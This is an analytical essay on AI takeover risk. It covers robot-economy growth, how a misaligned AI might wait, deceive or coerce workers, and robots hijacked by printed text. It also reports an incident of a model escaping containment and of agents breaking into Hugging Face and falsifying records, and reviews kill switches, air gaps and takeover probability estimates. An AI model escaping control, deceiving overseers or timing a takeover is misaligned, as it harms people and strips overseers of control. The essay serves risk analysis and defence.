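The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

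Most of these machines would be of little use to a rogue AI that needed to fix a leaking pipe. A typical industrial robot is an arm that repeats the same movement in the same spot, and engineers have set up its surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the federation's figures, reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of those move goods, and many others clean floors.

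Humanoid robots matter more here, because people built power stations and data centers for the human body, with stairs, door handles and hand tools. The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimeters sold in 2025. Most of the buyers wanted them to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) counted over 20,000 humanoids of all sizes, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before, but found only about 10% in real-world use. That is perhaps 2,000 robots, mostly in small trials, whereas the United States alone has several hundred thousand electricians.

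Even those 2,000 overstate how much human work the robots replaced, because many humanoids need a person to steer them remotely. Interact Analysis thinks no humanoid can yet combine working on its own, earning back its cost and switching between different tasks.

### What the best robot tests leave out

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Its most striking result comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. However, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini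 Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

This was a real factory, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the robot knew where the bins were and what a bracket looked like, whereas a repair robot has to find out what is wrong before it can do anything about it. A 96% success rate is also less impressive for long jobs. If a repair took 50 steps, each with a 96% chance of success and no second tries, the robot would complete it with probability

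0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13.

A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, provided that the mistake hadn't broken anything.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. In the results reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for its predecessor. It took a mug off a hook and put it on a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0%. Robots are improving fast, but one that fails to sweep up rubbish about half the time isn't ready to service an electrical transformer.

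Robot models trained on large and varied datasets still fail at unseen tasks and do worse with new objects and surroundings, according to Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of physical AI. They mention one exception, π0.5, which works fairly well in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The main shortage seems to be data, and the speed of progress is likely to depend on having enough of good quality, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Language models were trained on the enormous amount of text that people had already written, but hardly anyone has recorded the hand movements involved in work such as changing a pump.

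### Would a smart enough AI solve robotics?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks robots will follow soon after AI can do all the mental work that people do. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that any system able to do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning as it goes, which is most of what a robot needs. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when they have a competent controller. Amputees have farmed and welded with even a simple split hook. On this view, robots have mostly lacked a good enough controller, and language models are starting to provide one. These models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

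The history of remote control is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot, but weaker evidence about how long robots can keep working. A person with a split-hook prosthesis still has a body that heals and runs all day on a few meals, whereas Interact Analysis lists poor hardware endurance, immature AI and scarce data among the things holding humanoid robots back. Alt and colleagues expect advanced physical AI to need a different design and different training from language models, so skill at remote work may not carry over to physical work as easily as Binder thinks.

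The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and robotics has a separate survey wave, so the panel's AGI forecasts don't predict when AI could sustain itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039. Self-sufficient AI could follow within a few years if Binder is right, or take decades longer if the skeptics are right.

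### How fast could a robot economy grow?

A few thousand capable robots could keep one data center running. To replace people entirely, robots would also have to build more robots and the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. According to estimates, they could do this surprisingly quickly.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who become much more productive, and physical output might grow tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the whole system could copy itself about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The yearly estimate assumes that AI has already automated all mental work, and the last stage depends on a technology nobody has built.

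Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage by a different method, input-output analysis, which uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The column for aluminum, for example, might list the ore, electricity and machining that a ton of it takes. The question is how fast all the industries could grow together if they used their output to expand and robots did all the work. A standard way to write such a model is

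*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials that production uses up, *B* the equipment it ties up, and *g* is the growth rate. Output has to replace what production consumes and also supply the machines for next year's expansion. With a single industry, this becomes *g* = (1 − *a*)/*b*. As a hypothetical example, if a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and requires 90 cents' worth of machines, *g* is about 0.67 a year and output doubles in just over a year. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and also found a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

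Growth today is far slower because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. Robots would remove the labor limit, and they could be inexpensive. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces work that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. Binder assumes no new inventions and no superintelligence. Even if people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

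The start would be slower, because the first robot factories would have to compete with everyone else for machine tools and builders. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Factories might employ more people during the boom, in which case an AI counting on this growth to make people unnecessary would at first need them more.

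*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of this sort of growth. In its worse ending, governments give AI special economic zones to fill with robots and factories, and in 2030, once the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. At the end of 2025, the forecasters' new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had, and in 2026 they moved the date part of the way back. These revisions are about when AI will be clever enough to run a robot economy, and have little bearing on how fast that economy would grow afterwards.

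### Why it might take much longer

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people badly underestimate how hard it is to turn a working machine into an industry. He considers scaling up to be orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and says supply chains and customer support have to be built. His example is a self-driving taxi that dropped him off in the wrong place, even after he had spent over 20 minutes talking to customer support. After many years of work, such taxis were still very rare compared with ordinary cars.

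In its forecast for an ordinary market, Interact Analysis expects humanoids to reach large-scale commercial use only after 2032, with shipments for real-world work passing 700,000 a year by 2035. Both this and Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years could be right, because Binder's years begin when AI can do all human mental work, which might be long after 2035.

Binder's calculation can miss critical shortages because even 402 industries lump together thousands of products. A single industry may include both machines that many firms can make and a machine that only ASML can make, so its average figures can look fine even if one missing part would stop the whole industry. Knowing what a factory buys is also different from knowing how to run it. In the biology trial, written advice couldn't replace practice for the novices.

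Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that leftover human tasks would hardly limit it. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move over to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good answer about growth, but not about self-sufficiency. An economy 20 times the size of today's that still needed people for one task in 20 would stop if they disappeared, so those remaining tasks would be decisive for an AI considering killing everyone.

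The doubling time also determines how much warning people would get. A self-sufficient robot economy that began at a thousandth of the size of today's industry would need about ten doublings to match it. That would take ten years at Binder's rate and 80 years at the rate industrial robots are multiplying now. It could grow faster with help from existing factories, but their owners would have to take part.

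### What dependence proves

The dependence argument gives good reason to think that an AI that understood its situation and aimed to survive wouldn't kill everyone before it could replace them. This rules out the simplest scenario, in which a highly capable program escapes and releases a plague within days.

Needing people to keep it running would limit what a misaligned AI did much more than it would help people control it. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food and still ruled them. An AI that needed electricians could pay, deceive or threaten them, and people could still permanently lose control of it. People provide most of the support an AI needs without deciding to help it. For example, the power workers who supply the botnet that Amodei fears would keep working anyway to keep the electricity on for their own families.

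An AI could also wait, like the ones Karnofsky describes. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, argues that the hard part of getting rid of humanity is automating the economy, and that killing people afterwards is comparatively easy. The AI in its scenario therefore starts by supplying robots that make their owners rich. One commenter adds that the AI could ignore food, films and medicine, and concentrate on automating computers, transport, mining and weapons. The commenter finds it ironic that people will be happy to cooperate.

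However, waiting is risky for an AI too. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that an attempt to take over would succeed after *t* years, and let *h* be the yearly probability that people discover the AI's goals or replace it with a newer model. If it plans to wait *t* years, its overall chance of success is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ × *P*(*t*).

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in ten years. If *h* is 10%, waiting raises its overall chance to about 21%. If *h* is 30%, waiting lowers it to under 2%, so the AI would do better to act now, though it would probably fail. These figures are made up, but they show that an AI might not wait even if it still depends on people. AI companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model might have only months to act. Failed early attempts would be dangerous, but they would also warn people while there were still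 too few robots to do their work.

Finally, an AI that depends on people to keep it running might still attack them, because it misjudges whether it can survive without them or doesn't care whether it survives. Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a future AI could similarly misjudge how long the power would stay on. Another could pursue a goal that it expected to complete before the power failed. Either AI would soon stop running, but it could already have killed people by then.

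### Handing over the physical economy

Robots could also take over the work without any AI scheming to make that happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence through many small decisions to let AI do things better and more cheaply.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they can't function without us. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI could fill all of these roles, this reason to serve people would disappear. Laws and voting might protect people for a while, but the companies and agencies that relied most on AI would grow richest, and could use their wealth to change the laws. Each change would make the next harder to resist, until people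 could no longer reverse them.

Competition makes it hard for anyone to refuse the robots. Binder points out that if one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. He compares the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore citizens they don't need to tax. He also expects great wealth, and thinks everyone could live like a rich American within a decade or so of full automation, though whether they do would depend on politics.

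Alt and colleagues describe a physical side to this handover. As machines take over the work in a warehouse or port, its owners redesign the place around what machines do well, and people forget how to do the work. Cities were similarly redesigned around cars, and decades later planners are still struggling to undo the result.

One objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners don't work, yet they own property, vote in large numbers and often get what they want from governments. The horses that engines replaced could do neither. Oil wealth doesn't always make rulers ignore their people either. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. These examples are a good reason to doubt that people would automatically lose power once their work wasn't needed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs Norwegians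 to run its hospitals and its army. Nobody has seen institutions survive in a country that needs almost no one's work.

Another objection is that AI systems that really did what their users wanted could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. Slow disempowerment is therefore much less likely if alignment goes well. The problem remains, however, because an AI that faithfully serves a company may help that company win a race that everyone would prefer to call off. If a few owners ended up with all the machines, some humans would still be in control, but most people would have lost their influence.

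The handover could happen because it is profitable, which matters for the dependence argument. An AI waiting for self-sufficiency wouldn't need a secret robot factory if companies and governments were already building the robots in public. People who kept some essential work in human hands would keep some bargaining power, but they would have higher costs than their competitors for as long as they did so.

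### Safety problems with robots and drones

Long before robots could replace everyone, they would give software a direct way to hurt people. A robot's bad movement can break an arm immediately, while a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Alt and colleagues give the subtler example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Current safety standards barely cover this kind of danger because they mostly deal with the force of a collision.

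Robots can also receive instructions from things they see. Researchers have made robots misbehave by putting text on posters and bags, which worked in different lighting and from different angles. A hacker might need only a printed sign to redirect a delivery robot. Google DeepMind has released a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. According to 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The result is encouraging, but it is for Argon, not the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model that moved the arms in the factory.

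Testing robots for misaligned goals may be harder than testing chatbots. Companies run most large tests in simulation because real tests are slow and some would be dangerous, such as testing whether a robot will drop something on a child. But a capable model may detect that it is in a simulation, just as language models sometimes detect written tests. Models can also identify a danger when asked about it but fail to avoid it when acting. In one benchmark, making a model reason about safety before acting made it safer but considerably worse at its tasks.

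Military drones increase the risk because their owners want them to be dangerous. The Pentagon is investing in autonomous weapons for precision strikes as well as for supply and rescue, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists jamming, cybersecurity and ethical worries about lethal autonomy as obstacles to wider use. Alt and colleagues worry that drones could make coups easier. A general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. With enough drones, only a few people at the top would have to agree. A misaligned AI that controlled the drones wouldn't need even those few, and it could use the drones to enforce a surrender, much as occupying soldiers did in the Netherlands in 1940.

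Recalling a fleet of robots could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes one by one. Manufacturers can avoid some of these visits by keeping every robot connected to the internet so that they can stop it remotely, but an intruder could use the same connection to take over the whole fleet.

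## Could people switch off a rogue AI or wall off the physical world?

People own the buildings that AI runs in, and AI can't yet keep those buildings running alone. People can therefore try to switch off a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended, or keep it away from machinery, laboratories and weapons. Whether they can switch it off depends mostly on where it is running.

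### In its developer's data center

A rogue AI is easiest to stop if it runs only on its developer's computers. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece requires a computation on the developer's chips, so the developer can stop the model by no longer running those computations.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a halt system that works this way. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job running a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and if they find something dangerous enough, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests a computation, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has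 permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

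The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. On September 20, before OpenAI announced the system, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. It was trying to answer a research question and didn't resist being stopped. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

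A working halt system could have ended that run in under 20 minutes. But an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person could do 15 hours of human work in the 18 minutes before detection, and only about half an hour's worth in the 35 seconds it takes to shut it down. Faster detection would therefore help more than a faster switch.

OpenAI has also tried to make escapes less likely. In October, Campbell reported that the company said it was cutting off internet access while training its frontier models (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). If a model in training reaches the internet anyway, the training now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

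Stopping a research job hurts nobody, but it delays the company's work and costs it money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after the pause. After the September escape, OpenAI paused again and decided to start a new training run rather than continue with the model involved. Monitoring is also expensive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, cited estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, according to TechSpot. A competitor that skipped monitoring could run about a fifth more AI on the same chips.

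### When the developer doesn't want to stop

A company might refuse to switch off a profitable system, or might not believe that it was dangerous. No US law yet requires AI companies to keep a working off switch, but a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as an AI model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026), which covers far more than a permanent escape.

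Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If a system earned more than that, its owner would make more money by disobeying. The fine alone might therefore not deter the largest AI companies, though they would have other reasons to obey, such as the courts and their reputations.

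The bill probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

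### On a few outside servers

If an AI copied itself to a few rented or hijacked servers, its developer's off switch wouldn't work on the copies. Once the owners of those servers knew which machines held the copies, they could disconnect them within minutes, though they would lose some business and have to rebuild a few machines. Finding the copies could take days or months, and missing one might mean starting again. A large model needs specialized chips, so there would be fewer places to search.

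People may also struggle to work out what they are fighting. Even OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents Hugging Face had thrown out were its own. The same problem arose in a RAND exercise that simulated a US National Security Council meeting after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying the attacker was a key need for shaping the international response. If the United States wrongly blamed China, for example, it could provoke a conflict with a country whose help it needed to find the remaining copies of the agents.

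### All over the world

Michael Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of extinction, also examined the worst case for switching off a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens humanity, and can survive without human maintainers. He considers three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice.

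A nuclear-armed country could try to destroy a rogue AI's computers by detonating nuclear weapons in space. Each detonation would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. But the pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how many computers this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field strength to a tenth, so a data center might survive while the power grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

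Shutting down the internet would be less violent, and might stop the AI from spreading or its copies from working together, but the internet has no central switch. Twelve organisations run the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. Vermeer therefore thinks the directory may be a more practical target than the physical network. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might need the directory much less than people do. Physically disconnecting everything would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and many private links. Disabling only the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through.

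All of these methods would also disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial controls. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. He describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track it down and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But a hunter with enough independence to win might also escape control. Vermeer thinks such software is more likely to work than the other options, although it is still highly speculative.

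Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be reliable against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, so prevention matters most. This is a convincing case against counting on a last resort, but it doesn't show that people can't switch off a rogue AI. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and anything that would take lengthy negotiations with other countries. He also assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do yet. If the AI still needed technicians and diesel, governments would have more time to cooperate and search data centers one by one.

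### Inside essential services

An AI can be hard to switch off even if it doesn't hide or spread. Suppose a hospital network relies on an AI to schedule operations, order drugs and monitor patients. The AI runs in one known building, and managers can stop it in seconds. But if the staff no longer know how to do these tasks, patients may die when the AI stops, so the managers will hesitate unless they are sure something is wrong.

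How much harm it does to switch off such an AI depends on what people can use instead. If the hospital runs without the AI one day a month, a shutdown is a nuisance, but if it hasn't done so for ten years, a shutdown may do more harm than anything the AI has visibly done. Regular practice makes it less disruptive to shut the AI down on a suspicion, but the hospital must pay for skills and equipment it hardly ever uses.

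### Why defend the outside world?

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a good reason to protect the targets of an AI attack as well as confining the AI. Defenses that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also stop a criminal, a hostile government or a company from doing harm with a perfectly obedient one. Even AI that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Aligning one company's model would not provide either protection.

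Switching off a rogue superintelligence or walling off the physical world from it would require defenses it could not overcome, and nobody has shown that such defenses are possible. Weaker defenses could still stop weaker systems, or slow an attack long enough for people to switch the AI off.

### Air gaps and manual controls

An air gap physically separates a machine's controls from any outside network, so an AI can't send the machine commands over a network connection. People can still carry software across the gap, as someone apparently did when Stuxnet reached the centrifuges at Natanz. An AI would therefore need a person's help to cross an air gap, though that person might not know they were helping.

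Operators resist air gaps mostly for commercial reasons. A small water company may have one engineer for a dozen pumping stations, and remote access saves hours of driving. Equipment makers want to diagnose faults remotely, and an AI that improves a factory's efficiency needs live data from its machines. A one-way data link meets some of these needs. It sends sensor readings out and physically can't carry commands back in, so the engineer still has to drive to the pump to change anything.

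Manual controls let people undo the damage an intruder causes, as crews in Ukraine did when they closed circuit breakers by hand, but they don't keep the intruder out. Some protective devices need neither software nor staff. A spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the computer sends. Such devices protect against explosions and burst pipes much better than against subtler harm, such as slightly wrong doses of chlorine. They are cheap compared with trained crews, who look like an unnecessary expense in years without an attack.

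### Screening DNA orders

Screening means comparing each DNA order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This blocks part of the laboratory route before anyone has made something that can copy itself. It works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI placed the order.

Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but buyers can still go to suppliers that don't. Those suppliers have an advantage, because screening delays honest customers and DNA is cheap enough that even a small added cost matters. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so fewer orders go through suppliers. Screening software has to keep up with AI too. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening programs missed some toxins that AI had redesigned.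 After the software makers improved them, the programs caught most of the redesigned toxins. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would remove the advantage of skipping the checks, but only in countries that passed such a law.

### Limits on what an AI may use

Stix and colleagues recommend controlling the surroundings of AI that a company has deliberately put to work, since nobody yet knows which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They divide these surroundings into three parts. The deployment context is the job and the place where the AI does it. Affordances are the things it could use to affect the world, such as a web browser or a bank account. Permissions are what it may do with them.

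A power company that wants an AI agent to order spare parts should first ask whether the setting is high-stakes, which it is, and whether a mistake could spread to other systems. It should then ask which affordances the agent needs. The agent needs the parts catalogue and a way to pay, but not a connection to the control room. The company should then give it the fewest permissions that will do the job, perhaps letting it spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers and requiring it to ask a person about anything else. With these limits, the agent could still order the wrong pump, but it would have trouble hiring a stranger, booking laboratory time or opening a circuit breaker.

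These limits can narrow all the physical routes at once, and a company can adopt them today without solving alignment. They don't stop an AI that breaks into systems it wasn't given access to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. Users may also do this without being manipulated, because it is convenient. A manager who has approved 500 orders in a row without finding a mistake starts to see the approval step as a waste of time.

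Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to gradually weaken the limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then set it off. They think society is highly likely to face such a threat eventually, but they give no date or probability, and almost any hazard that never goes away will cause trouble eventually. Their more useful point is that solving alignment wouldn't end the need for limits, because even a perfectly aligned system can malfunction.

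### Human control of weapons

Keeping people in charge of weapons closes the most direct physical route, in which an AI uses force through machines an army has already built. It also preserves the protection of having soldiers who can refuse an order.

Military pressure makes it harder to keep humans in control of weapons. A missile defense system may have seconds to respond, which is too little time for a committee or even one careful officer to decide. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that chooses its own target is more useful where jamming is common. Each side also fears that the other will remove human control first. Even where an officer must approve an AI's recommendations, one who approves a hundred an hour may formally be in control but have no time to disagree with any of them.

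In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

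Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 statement, including drones, but no text defines "involved". It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a general once approved the software. There is also no agreed way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for permission depends on software that its owner can change overnight. The agreement still has some value, because each leader now has a reason to complain if the other openly abandons human control, but it would be rash to count it as a barrier.

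### Warning signs and emergency plans

All of these defenses work better with early warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to spot an approaching attack. Analysts first list indicators, the things they would expect to see if the threat were growing, and then look for indications, documented cases in which those things have happened. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization and drift, meaning a gradual loss of alignment during use. The warning level then depends on where indications appear and how serious they are:

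| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
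| 5 | Fundamental failure of controls, with harm on a large scale and few ways to contain it |

The Hugging Face attack, five months after the report came out, is hard to place on this scale. The agents took resources without permission, tried to falsify records and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4, but they did it during a controlled test, which suggests level 1. In 2026 harm began in several tests, yet both the scale and the kill switch bill treat a test as a safe place to discover bad behavior.

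Some of the indicators are also hard to track because they involve hiding. People see deception only when it fails, so a fall in reported cases could mean that AI systems have become more honest or better at deceiving people. Level 5 is of little use as a warning, because by then corrective measures have stopped working. Useful decisions therefore have to come at the lower levels, when the evidence is still ambiguous and stopping looks like an overreaction.

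Emergency plans can settle some of those decisions in advance. The institute where Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues work ran two crisis exercises and found that policymakers knew little about what loss of control could involve. Vermeer argues that governments that had already agreed on a response could act locally and together, instead of having to choose between drastic measures that one country can take alone. A plan should name who can order a shutdown and include a way to reach them if the internet is down.

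It should also list the signs that automatically stop a system. A rule that any unapproved channel between agents halts the test until somebody explains it would have stopped OpenAI's agents when staff first found their message board, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The rule would also have stopped some harmless tests, and the company would have had to accept that beforehand.

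## How are estimates calculated, and what does the physical step change?

An air gap or a well-rehearsed shutdown makes an AI takeover less likely, but how much less depends on what else would have to go wrong. People who calculate the probability of a takeover usually break it into steps and estimate the probability of each one.

The arithmetic is simple. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

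If a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of escaping, and a 20% chance of taking over once it has escaped, it has a 10% chance of doing both. Multiplying probabilities like this works for any number of steps, provided that each is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns "APS" systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In other words, they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six premises, all by 2070:

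1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
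6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

All six figures are Carlsmith's own judgments. He draws on forecasts of AI progress for the first, and he doubts the second mostly because collections of specialized programs might do the work instead. He calls the estimate unstable. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

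In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Someone who thinks in late 2026 that APS systems already exist, or soon will, could reach about 10% by setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged.

### Changing the fifth step

Physical barriers mainly affect the fifth step, where an AI that seeks power has to get it and keep it. Carlsmith stresses that success is far from guaranteed, for reasons much like Timothy B. Lee's. He thinks automated factories and vehicles would be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers.

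If *d* is the probability of the fifth step and the other five keep Carlsmith's values, the result is about 0.128 × *d*. The low and high values of *d* below are illustrations, not anyone's forecast:

| Probability of the fifth step | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 (illustration) | About 0.5% |
| 0.40 (Carlsmith) | About 5% |
| 0.90 (illustration) | About 12% |

A skeptic who thinks software can rarely get the physical help it needs might choose 4%, and someone who thinks it could easily buy that help might choose 90%. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed even more. David Thorstad put the fifth step at 0.5%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it at 95%.

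However, the fifth step can't raise the result above 13%, even if *d* is 1. Anyone who estimates 50% must also disagree with some of Carlsmith's other 2021 figures, such as the one for how hard alignment is.

The fifth step isn't purely physical either. Let *m* be the probability that the AI can get the physical work done, through robots, hired workers or threats. Let *a* be the probability that it disempowers humanity if it can, and *b* the probability that it does so anyway if it can't, perhaps because people depend on it too much to switch it off. Then

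*d* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

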